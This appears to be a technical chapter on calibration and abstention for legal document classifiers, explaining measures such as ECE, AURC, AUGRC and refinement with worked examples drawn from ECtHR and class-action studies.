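*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) includes an early legal test of temperature scaling. It collected about 10,800 complaints filed between 2012 and 2022 in American class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, and trained models to classify each case as a win or a loss for the plaintiff. Nearly all the wins were settlements. The models read the plaintiff's allegations, which avoids the hindsight in facts that a court writes up after deciding a case.

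The four models in the calibration test each classified only 65% or 66% of the complaints correctly. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply after scaling.

| Model | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| CaseLawBERT | 25.7 | 2.6 |
| LegalRoBERTa | 28.0 | 1.9 |

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but underconfidence alone cannot explain the first column. With two labels, confidence in the top label is never below 50%, so a model with 66% accuracy that was underconfident throughout could have an ECE of at most about 16. LEGAL-BERT's ECE was 24.8, which points to overconfidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 91%, and an office that accepted labels with confidence of at least 0.90 would have accepted many that were little better than guesses.

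The three models with legal pretraining were worse calibrated than plain BERT before scaling and better calibrated after it. It is therefore risky to judge a model's probabilities by its legal pretraining, or to reject a model because its raw probabilities are poor.

Scaling did not make the models better at the task. A perfectly calibrated two-label classifier with 66% accuracy can give at most 40% of its predictions a confidence of 0.90 or more, and only if all the others have a confidence of 0.50. At k = 10, it would pass at least 60% of complaints to a reviewer, if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

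Semo and colleagues asked legal experts from their company and final-year law students to classify 200 complaints and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The reviewers were right 53.5% of the time, slightly less than the 54% they would have scored by answering "win" every time, since 108 of the cases were wins. On the 45 complaints where they gave a confidence of 4 or 5, they were right 60% of the time, but that sample is too small to show much. A Longformer, a language model that accepts longer texts, scored 63% on the same 200 complaints. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.1 before scaling and 2.3 after, compared with 17.5 for the reviewers.

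With reviewers like these, abstaining would make little sense. Their error rate e is about 0.47, so at k = 10 the rule from the previous section accepts any label whose probability of error is at most 0.10 + 0.47 = 0.57. With two labels, a calibrated classifier's top label never has a probability of error above 0.50, so the rule always accepts it. That could change if reviewers saw more than the complaint, such as the court's record in similar suits.

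### When judges disagree

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, which requires a correct label for every document. Where competent people disagree, researchers usually take the majority's answer as correct. This can make a classifier look badly calibrated even when its probabilities reflect the disagreement accurately. Suppose ten judges split six to four on every case, and the classifier gives the majority's label a probability of 0.60 each time. Its probabilities match the judges' split exactly, but when scored against the majority label, the classifier has an accuracy of 100%, an average confidence of 60% and an ECE of 0.40.

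Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an ideal classifier that returned the share of people who chose each label. It had an accuracy of 1.00 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. An ordinary fine-tuned model had a lower ECE, 0.14, but an accuracy of only 0.74. The ideal classifier could reach an ECE of zero only by reporting complete certainty about sentences on which people disagree.

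Court votes are a natural place to study this. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) extracts the judges' votes from about 11,000 ECtHR judgments, using phrases such as "by nine votes to eight". The data contain 17,604 pairs of a case and an article that the applicant alleged the state had violated, and the judges split on about 7% of them. A single judge dissented in about 60% of the seven-judge chamber votes that Xu and colleagues analysed for disagreement.

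Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT to classify which articles the Court found violated, given the facts and the list of alleged articles. They compared the ordinary model with a temperature-scaled version and with one trained on the judges' vote shares instead of yes-or-no outcomes. They measured ECE against the majority, and also the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote. With two outcomes, this distance is the difference between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If the model gives 0.95 and four of seven judges find a violation, the distance is 0.38. The table shows both measures multiplied by 100 and averaged over three training runs.

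| Version | ECE, all pairs | Distance, all pairs | Distance, unanimous votes | Distance, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.8 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Temperature-scaled | 3.0 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| Trained on vote shares | 22.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 40.7 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the ECE but moved the probabilities further from the judges' votes overall, because the chosen temperatures, between 5.5 and 5.8, sharply lowered high confidences. At 5.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.70, which is further from a unanimous vote but closer to a split one. The distance therefore rose on the 1,463 unanimous pairs in the test set and fell on the 112 split pairs. Xu and colleagues do not count the fall as a real improvement, since the scaling flattened all the probabilities and did not identify the contested cases. Training on vote shares did little to reduce the distance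 and lowered classification performance.

With these temperatures, a classifier that uses a fixed threshold would also abstain on almost every document. After scaling at a temperature of 5.5, a prediction's confidence reaches 0.90 only if it was originally above 0.99999.

The ordinary model did worse on split votes, with an F1 score of 0.54 compared with 0.69 on unanimous ones. But among the split cases, a measure of each case's difficulty for the model had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges had divided. A low confidence score is therefore a poor guide to how contested a case was. Some facts about the case may be a better guide. Xu and colleagues found more disagreement when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, so an office could send such cases to a person regardless of the classifier's confidence.

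*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a good argument against replacing majority labels entirely with vote shares. The share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. If judges make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not, a large majority vote is much more reliable than any one judge. The same arithmetic applies to forecasting a vote. If each of seven judges independently has a 60% chance of finding a violation, the majority will find one 71% of the time. With the 17 judges of the Court's Grand Chamber, the figure is 80%. Real judges deliberate together, so their votes are not independent, but a vote share of 0.60 is still not the same as a 60% chance of winning.

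A court's majority vote is the legal outcome of the case, whereas a majority of annotators only approximates a true answer. ECE against the majority is therefore the right measure for someone building an index of past outcomes, even if it barely reflects how divided the judges were. Vote shares are more useful to a lawyer preparing a similar case for a different bench. Developers could report calibration against both, and show split cases separately so that the more numerous unanimous cases do not hide them.

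### Confidence in large language models

In *Large Legal Fictions*, an early study of calibration on legal questions, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four general-purpose models about American federal cases, including who wrote an opinion and whether two cases agreed. All four were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Calibration was also worse for lower courts and for more complex questions. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

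*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released between 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model was asked to state the probability that its answer was right. Across all question sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. Models were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages but overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. These puzzles test reasoning, not knowledge of law, and only 86 remained after the researchers removed any that a model had failed to answer in a usable form. A second experiment varied difficulty more carefully by asking models to guess a person's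 age at death within different margins of error. For a margin of one year, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being correct was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

This pattern is a problem for abstention because a correction fitted on routine documents, where a model is underconfident, would raise its confidence on hard ones, where it is already too high. An office should therefore include hard documents in its calibration sample and check them separately.

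Stated confidence also comes in round numbers. In the age experiment, models without a separate reasoning mode gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Raising a threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 may therefore change nothing, while raising it just past 0.95 can reject a large group of documents at once. More importantly, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the others. Newer models may do better still, so the nine-point gap is not necessarily a fixed property of language models.

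The alternative is to use the probability that the model assigns to its answer while generating it. Mattei and Loureiro, summarising earlier research, note that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse. Michael and colleagues describe one way reasoning can do this. If a model has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of then writing "C" is close to 1, whether or not C is right.

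Recent results on contracts suggest that a model's probabilities may not show which of its labels are likely to be wrong. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) had ten open models decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The test covered 123 contracts with 17 statements each, and the models wrote an explanation before giving the label. The paper then checked whether the label's probability tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is a test of ranking, not calibration. Only two small models, Gemma-4 E2B and E4B, passed for all three labels in every run. The most accurate model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time but passed for none of them. Some of the failures may reflect too few examples, since contradictions are rare in the data. An office that wants such a model to abstain should still check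 first, on its own contracts, that low-probability labels are wrong more often. If they are not, adjusting the temperature will not help much.

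## Measuring rejection rates and the accuracy of accepted predictions

An office considering a reject option wants to know how many reviews it will need and how many errors will remain among the accepted predictions. The usual measures all use the classifier's confidence in its label for each test document and whether that label was right. The table illustrates these measures with ten invented cases. Each row shows the results if the classifier accepts that case and every case above it.

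| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.92 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 0.70 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
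| 0.55 | Right | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

### Results at one threshold

With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier labels six of ten cases and passes the other four to a person, so coverage is 60% and the rejection rate is 40%. One of the six labels is wrong, so the selective risk is 16.7% and accuracy on the accepted cases is 83.3%.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2 |

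Three more rates follow from the same counts:

caught-error rate = rejected wrong / all wrong = 2/3 = 67%

escaped-error rate = accepted wrong / all documents = 1/10 = 10%

wasted-review rate = rejected right / all rejected = 2/4 = 50%

Each of these rates can make a classifier look better than it is. The caught-error rate reaches 100% if the classifier rejects everything. The escaped-error rate falls when the classifier becomes more accurate, but also when it rejects more. A low wasted-review rate may only mean that the classifier is poor, since most of what a poor classifier rejects would have been wrong. A review can also be called wasted only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand that the label was right.

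The rates also have different denominators, which are easy to confuse. Saka summarises one result as 0.5% of errors escaping and 96.3% of would-be errors caught, but the paper defines the 0.5% as a share of all cases. If both figures were shares of errors, they would add up to 100%.

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes three measures to be read together: accepted accuracy, rejection quality (how well the rejected set concentrates the errors) and classification quality. Classification quality is the share of documents that the system handles correctly, by accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one. In the example it is (5 + 2)/10 = 70%, the same as the classifier's accuracy without abstention. Abstention seems to gain nothing because this measure gives an unnecessary review the same weight as an accepted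 error, which is rarely sensible in law.

A measure that includes costs avoids this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a utility that combines coverage C, selective risk R and a required accuracy τ:

U = C × (1 − R − τ)

Suppose an error costs as much as k reviews, τ is set to 1 − 1/k, and reviewers make no mistakes. Then U is positive exactly when abstaining costs less than reviewing everything. At k = 5, U is 0.6 × (0.833 − 0.80) = 0.02. The ten cases cost as much as 9 reviews with abstention, 10 if a person reviews them all and 15 if the classifier always answers. At k = 10, U is −0.04, and the same three costs are 14, 10 and 30. Catching two-thirds of the errors is not enough at this error cost, so the office should review everything or find a better threshold.

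### What to compare the numbers with

A rejection rate of 40% is of little use alone for judging a classifier. For example, a classifier might mislabel three of ten documents and reject the four with the lowest confidence. If all three errors are among those four, the six accepted labels are correct. If the errors have the highest confidence, half of the accepted labels are wrong. An accuracy of 83% on accepted documents is just as hard to judge alone, because another classifier might reach 83% on every document without sending any for review.

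Random rejection is a useful first baseline. If the office chose the four cases for review at random, it would on average leave selective risk at 30%, catch 40% of the errors and waste 70% of the reviews. Choosing them by confidence score lowered selective risk to 16.7%, caught 67% of the errors and wasted 50% of the reviews.

The second baseline is a classifier that always gives the most common label. On the 1,000-case ECtHR test set, always answering "violation" is 89.8% accurate at full coverage. Saka's untuned system was right on only 85.9% of the cases it accepted, at 29% coverage. The tuned version reached 96.8% at 14% coverage, which is clearly better than the baseline but leaves 860 of every 1,000 cases for a person to review. Per 1,000 cases, the baseline makes 102 errors and requires no reviews, while the tuned system makes about 5 errors in the cases it accepts. If the reviewers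 make no errors, the tuned system prevents about 97 errors with 860 reviews, or nearly nine reviews per error. It is then worth using instead of the baseline only if an error costs more than about nine reviews.

A classifier that always answers "violation" is useless to someone looking for cases in which the Court found no violation, but overall accuracy does not reveal this. Studies should therefore report results separately for each true label. Some researchers instead test on a balanced sample, as Saka did when comparing language models on 100 cases of each outcome. The majority baseline on a balanced sample is 50%, so accuracy on it is not comparable with accuracy on the full test set.

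*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. It divides each classifier's selective risk by the error rate of always choosing the majority label on the same accepted examples. A ratio of 0 means the classifier made no errors, and 1 means it did no better than always choosing the majority label. With the top probability as the confidence score, the ratio on datasets with two labels fell from about 0.49 at 99% coverage to 0.36 at 70%.

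The constant answer should be scored on the same accepted documents as the classifier, because abstention can change the mix of labels. On seven benchmark datasets where the rarer label made up at most a quarter of the data, all but two of the methods accepted proportionally fewer documents with that label as coverage fell. Suppose an ECtHR classifier accepts 500 cases, 485 of them with a violation. Always answering "violation" would be 97% accurate on those cases. If the classifier is also 97% accurate on them, that shows its confidence scores can pick out typical cases, but not that it can tell the two outcomes apart.

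### The risk-coverage curve

The third and fifth columns of the ten-case table give the points of the risk-coverage curve. The curve zigzags because there are so few cases. The error at 0.95 raises selective risk to 33.3%, and the next three correct labels bring it down to 16.7%. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 doubles coverage and halves the risk, whereas accepting more cases usually raises the risk.

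Many offices start from a required accuracy. Saka reports the greatest coverage that meets it, under the name Selective Accuracy Constraint:

SAC(a) = the largest coverage at which accepted accuracy is at least a

In the example, SAC(80%) is 60% and SAC(85%) is only 20%. This measure is easy to use but unstable, since one confident error can lower it sharply. On Saka's balanced sample, 42% of cases could be accepted at 95% accuracy using a pipeline based on word frequencies, but almost none could be accepted using a language model's own probability. Saka recalibrated the scores on the same cases used to draw these curves, so the 42% is probably too high.

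To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers usually calculate the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the common formula, the mean of the selective risks when the classifier accepts its k most confident predictions, for every k from 1 to n (here k is a number of documents, not a cost):

AURC = (1/n) Σ_k R_k

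The AURC, which is the average of the ten selective risks in the table, is 0.212. Lower is better. For a classifier with three errors in ten, the best possible value is 0.065, and a random ranking gives 0.30 on average, which is the error rate. AURC therefore depends on both accuracy and ranking quality, and a very accurate classifier can have a low AURC even if its confidence scores are useless. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes the same problem for the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which favours models that are already accurate at full coverage.

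Published areas also follow different conventions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the coverage range, which would turn 0.212 into 0.219. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) uses AURC for the area under a curve of accuracy against rejection rate, so a larger area is better. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports areas from 16 to 3,554, apparently because it adds up the risks without dividing by the number of examples. Its BERT model has an area of 33.8 on one dataset and 514.8 on another that is about 25 times larger. Dividing by the number of examples gives about 0.08 and 0.05, which reverses the order.

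*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to rescale the area so that an ideal ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In the example this gives (0.212 − 0.065)/(0.30 − 0.065) = 0.63, so using the confidence scores achieves a little over a third of the possible improvement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a similar ratio in which higher is better, and leaves out rejection rates above 75% as impractical.

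### Reversed pairs and refinement

Comparing every right prediction with every wrong one also measures ranking quality directly. A pair is reversed if the wrong prediction has the higher confidence. In the example, the error at 0.95 ranks above five right predictions, the error at 0.75 above two, and the error at 0.60 above one, for a total of eight reversed pairs.

Xin and colleagues introduced the reversed pair proportion (RPP), which divides this count by n²:

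RPP = reversed pairs / n² = 8/100 = 0.08

RPP's denominator counts all pairs of predictions, although only pairs of one right and one wrong prediction can be reversed. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the problem with two classifiers tested on ten examples each. One is right on six and the other on nine, and both have seven reversed pairs, so both have an RPP of 0.07. But the first has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs that could be reversed, so its ranking is better than random. The second has only 9 × 1 = 9, and its single error ranks above seven of its nine right predictions, which is worse than random. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, is also nearly the same for both, at 0.863 and 0.865.

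Gu and Hopkins therefore proposed refinement, which divides by the number of pairs that could be reversed. With c right predictions out of n, the version that Santosh and colleagues use for ECtHR cases is

refinement = reversed pairs / (c × (n − c)) = 8/(7 × 3) = 0.38

On this scale, 0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is the average for random scores, and 1 is the worst possible ranking. The original version subtracts this value from one, so higher is better and the same ten cases score 0.62. A reader who confuses the two versions will mistake the worst confidence scores for the best. Apart from ties, the original version equals the AUROC for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

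Refinement does not measure accuracy. A classifier that is wrong on 99 documents out of 100 has perfect refinement if its one right prediction has the highest confidence. Refinement also gives equal weight to pairs near the threshold and pairs far from it, and it is undefined when a classifier makes no errors. Gu and Hopkins advise reporting it with a measure that includes accuracy whenever a training method might change the predictions as well as the confidence scores.

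### When the area favours the worse ranking

The area under the risk-coverage curve has another flaw. The ten-case classifier, A, and a second classifier, B, each make three errors in ten cases. When each ranks its cases by confidence, A's errors are third, seventh and ninth, and B's are fifth, sixth and seventh.

| Measure (lower is better) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs out of 21 | 8 | 9 |
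| AURC | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| AUGRC (explained below) | 0.125 | 0.135 |

The two are equally accurate and A has the slightly better ranking, yet B has the better AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive a formula that explains why. They rewrite the area as an average in which each error has a weight that depends only on its rank. For the error in place k, counted from the most confident prediction, the weight is

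weight = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n

A's error at 0.95 is in third place and has a weight of 1.43, against 0.48 and 0.21 for A's other two errors, so it accounts for about two-thirds of A's area. In a test set of 1,000 documents, an error in first place has a weight of about 7.5, while the average weight over all places is 1.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is unsuitable for comparing methods. In a real example from image classification, one method scored better on AURC even though it was less accurate and worse at ranking its correct predictions above its errors, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

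Their alternative is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It averages the escaped-error rate over all coverage levels instead of the selective risk. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For A, the AUGRC is (8/21) × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045 = 0.125. An error ranked first now has only about twice the average weight. Improving either accuracy or ranking while keeping the other fixed always improves the score. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three methods ranked best on five of the datasets.

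AUGRC is a better summary than AURC for legal classifiers. It counts a confident error at every threshold where that prediction would be accepted. AURC gives such errors extra weight because few other predictions are accepted at the lowest coverage levels, where hardly any office would operate. Wrong or disputed labels are also common in legal data, and a few of them among the most confident predictions can determine which method has the better AURC. Researchers should still read the most confident errors one by one, because these can end up in a court filing.

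An office that has already chosen a threshold doesn't need either area. B would be better for an office that accepts 40% of its cases, and A for one that accepts 60%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in its experiments between the area and the rate of missed critical cases at a fixed coverage.

### Cases with several labels

A classifier that assigns ECtHR articles can abstain on one article or on the whole case, and its measured rejection rate and accuracy depend heavily on which is counted. In *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019) distinguish the Hamming loss, which counts wrong labels, from the subset 0/1 loss, which counts a whole document as wrong if any of its labels is. Suppose a classifier answers 14 yes-or-no questions per case and is right on each 97% of the time, independently of the others. It labels only 65% of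 cases without a mistake. If it abstains on 10% of the questions, again independently, it answers 90% of the questions but fully labels only 23% of the cases. Violations of different articles are not independent, so the actual gap would differ, but researchers who report "90% coverage" still need to specify whether they mean questions or cases.

Whether to measure coverage and risk per article or per case depends on the work. A researcher who collects cases about freedom of expression needs the figures for that one article, while a clerk who must open the file whenever any article is undecided needs them per case.

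Penalties also depend on whether predictions are scored by article or by case. If every abstention carries the same penalty and errors are counted per label, Nguyen and Hüllermeier show that the best policy is to apply Chow's rule to each article separately. They also allow each further abstention on the same document to carry a smaller penalty than the one before. This seems closer to legal work, because a reviewer who has read the facts to decide about the right to a fair trial needs little extra time to decide about freedom of expression. If a prediction is useful only when the whole case is correct, separate probabilities for each article are generally not enough, and the classifier has to estimate the probabilities of combinations of articles.

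The result also depends on the method of averaging. Santosh and colleagues report macro-averages, which give every article equal weight. Suppose a classifier answers all 1,000 cases for one article with 5 errors, and 200 cases for another with 40 errors. The selective risks are 0.5% and 20%, and their macro-average is 10.25%. Pooling the answers gives 45 errors in 1,200, or 3.75%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled one mostly reflects the first article.

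Rare articles can make the macro-average risk misleading. Five of the 14 articles in the study by Santosh and colleagues had each been violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases. If they are as rare in the test set, always answering "no" is more than 99% accurate on each. The five low risks then reduce the macro-average, although the classifier may never have recognised a violation. Refinement does not solve this, because for a rare article it is calculated from only a handful of errors. A table with one row per article, including the number of violations, is more informative than any average.

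### Thresholds, small samples and ties

Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results makes a classifier look better than it is. At k = 10, the best threshold for the ten cases is 0.97, which accepts two correct labels and has a total cost of eight reviews, compared with 14 at 0.85. But 0.97 is the best choice only because the highest-confidence error happened to be at 0.95 rather than 0.98. The usual safeguard is to set the threshold on separate calibration documents. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for a target coverage. To accept 60% of documents, the threshold is set at the confidence score that 40% of the calibration documents fall below.

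Coverage on new documents can still miss the target. In an image experiment in *SelectiveNet* (2019), a threshold on the top probability was set for 75% coverage but accepted only 64% of images. With the same shortfall, an office that planned to review 25 of every 100 documents would have to review 36. The 2024 benchmark found smaller deviations. On its two-label datasets, the methods reached their target coverage in only 40% to 57% of tests, but most shortfalls were small. Those tests split the data at random, whereas legal classifiers usually handle later cases than the ones used for calibration. Researchers should therefore report both target and achieved coverage.

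At low coverage, few accepted predictions remain for measuring accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting a selective risk based on fewer than 50 accepted predictions. Even if all 50 are right, the true error rate could be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the ECtHR test set, only 102 cases have no violation, so as coverage falls, estimates for that outcome become unreliable long before those for the whole set. Zhou and colleagues show that area estimates are also generally biased in finite samples, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Results also vary between training runs. Gu and Hopkins trained each of their models ten times with different random starting points and found that refinement varied considerably.

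Ties matter most for language models that state their confidence in round numbers. Suppose a model gives 95% for each of the first three of the ten cases. No threshold can separate them, so the AURC depends on how the software orders them. It is 0.212 if the wrong label comes last among the three and 0.362 if it comes first. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order, which gives 0.279 here regardless of the order of the file.

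A similar problem arises when researchers rotate the test portion, as with the ten portions of the Overruling task. Each portion is then tested with a separately trained model, and a confidence of 0.90 from one model may not mean the same as 0.90 from another. According to the Pap smear study, an area calculated on the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the separate areas. The study reports the average.

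### What a complete report should state

Researchers can help readers most by publishing the table of four counts (accepted right, accepted wrong, rejected right and rejected wrong) at each threshold they recommend, with a separate table for each label. Readers can then calculate every single-threshold rate and apply their own value of k. Published legal studies give less than this. In their main comparisons, Santosh and colleagues average the area, RPP and refinement over many settings. These averages are suitable for comparing methods, but an office cannot use them to work out how many cases it would have to review. Saka's table gives coverage, accepted accuracy, and caught and escaped errors at two required accuracies, but leaves out the accuracy of always answering "violation".

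The counts need some context:

- the source and dates of the test documents, how common each label is, and whether the text was written before or after the decision;
- the accuracy at full coverage, the accuracy of always giving the most common label (on all documents and on the accepted ones), and the result of random rejection;
- the confidence score, the threshold, the documents used to choose it, and the target and achieved coverage;
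- whether coverage counts labels or whole cases, and how the averages were formed;
- the number of accepted predictions behind each rate, with a margin of error and the variation between training runs.

A study that compares methods should add the full risk-coverage curve and the AUGRC, and state the formula for every summary measure and whether higher or lower values are better. If users will see the confidence scores or set thresholds based on costs, the study should also report calibration. Some uses need further tests, such as those where the right label may be missing from the list or where errors may affect some groups of people more than others.

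Finally, researchers should measure the reviewers' accuracy on the rejected documents. If the reviewer in the ten-case example repeats one of the two caught errors, two of the ten final labels are wrong instead of one, and none of the measures above would show the extra error.

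## Which design choices make a legal model's confidence more useful

A developer who wants better confidence scores can start from a different pretrained model, change the loss (the quantity that training minimises), or compute the scores differently. In their 2024 ECtHR study, Santosh and colleagues tested all 80 combinations of five pretrained models, four losses and four confidence scores, averaging five training runs for each. All five models are encoders, the BERT-style networks that dominated legal classification before large language models. The results are therefore partly of historical interest, although developers of newer systems face similar choices.

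### Scores from repeated runs

The simplest of the four scores is the top-label probability from a single run. The other three come from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same document through the network several times, ten in this study. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes the method as a less demanding alternative to an ensemble, which requires developers to train several models from scratch. Monte Carlo dropout still needs about ten times as much computing per document as a single run.

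For each article of the Convention, the ten runs give ten probabilities of a violation, which the three scores use differently:

- Sampled maximum probability averages the ten values and takes the probability of the likelier answer.
- Probability variance measures how widely the ten values are spread. A wider spread means lower confidence.
- BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) compares the uncertainty of the average with the average uncertainty of the single runs. A larger difference means lower confidence.

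BALD measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and highest at a probability of 0.5:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

BALD = H(average of the p values) − average of the H(p) values

Suppose all ten runs give a probability of 0.60 for one case, while for another case five runs give 0.99 and five give 0.21. The average is 0.60 for both cases, so the first score is the same for both. Variance and BALD are both 0 for the first case, and 0.15 and about 0.39 for the second. These two scores measure only disagreement between runs, so they give the first case the highest possible confidence even though no run strongly favoured either answer.

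Santosh and colleagues suggest that BALD did slightly better than the other two because it also captures ambiguity in the data. This explanation does not fit the standard definition above. The formula in their paper adds the two entropy terms, whereas the standard formula subtracts one from the other, so it is unclear which version they computed.

### Losses that target confidence

Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct label and does not directly control how confidence compares between documents. The confident-error regularizer, which Xin and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a penalty for every pair in which a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one:

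penalty = max(0, s_wrong − s_right)²

If the wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.95 and the right one 0.80, the penalty is the square of the difference, 0.15² = 0.0225. If the wrong one has 0.70, there is no penalty because its confidence is lower than the right one's. On general-language tasks, the best regularized versions reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 10%, with little effect on accuracy.

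Comparing all pairs of training documents would take too long, so the method compares only documents in the same small batch. The ECtHR experiments used batches of eight cases for the smaller models and two for the largest. A batch of two contains at most one pair per article and seldom includes a violation of a rare article.

The second alternative adds the expected calibration error to the ordinary loss. This error is hard to minimise because accuracy within a bin changes in jumps, so training has no smooth gradient to follow. The estimate is also very noisy, because each batch has only eight cases to spread across ten bins.

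Gambler's loss gives the model an extra output for abstaining:

loss = −log(p_true + p_abstain / r)

With r = 1.25, putting all the probability on "abstain" is as good as giving the true label a probability of 0.80, so the model can learn to abstain on cases where it would give the true label a lower probability.

In gambler's loss, r has to lie between 1 and 2 when there are two possible answers. At r = 1, the model gets a perfect score by abstaining on everything. Above 2, giving each answer a probability of 0.5 always beats abstaining. Santosh and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 6.5 and 14. If they applied the loss to each article as a separate yes-or-no question, as their description suggests, none of these values rewards sensible abstention. Their weak results for gambler's loss may therefore be due more to these settings than to the method.

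### The confidence score mattered most

Changing only the confidence score improved how one LegalBERT model ranked its predictions. When the model classified violations with the allegations supplied, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 18.01 with top-label probability and 11.45 with BALD. The macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over articles) was 57.97 in both cases because the predicted labels were the same and only the order in which the classifier would accept them changed.

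The paper does not explain the scale of these areas, but they appear to be sums of the selective risks over the 1,000 test cases, as in the work of Xin and colleagues. An area of 18.01 would then mean an average selective risk of 1.8% per article, and 11.45 would mean 1.1%. Such low risks are plausible because "no violation" is the right answer for most articles in most cases.

Averaging the appendix results over all models and losses gives the following areas.

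| Confidence score | Alleged articles | Violated articles, allegations supplied | Violated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label probability | 23.8 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Sampled maximum probability | 17.4 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| Probability variance | 17.4 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| BALD | 17.2 | 10.7 | 12.0 |

Each dropout score beat top-label probability in all 60 combinations of model, loss and task, though these comparisons are not independent because they use one court's cases and the same few models. For violated articles, average refinement also improved, from 0.17 with top-label probability to 0.09 with the dropout score BALD, so a wrong prediction ranked above a right one about half as often.

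The results do not show which dropout score is best. The lowest area for violated articles, 8.21, comes from probability variance on a regularized LexLM-base model, a combination the paper highlights. The other two dropout scores have areas of 11.44 and 11.34 on the same model, but refinement is almost identical for all three. The gap could be due to a few very confident errors or a misprint.

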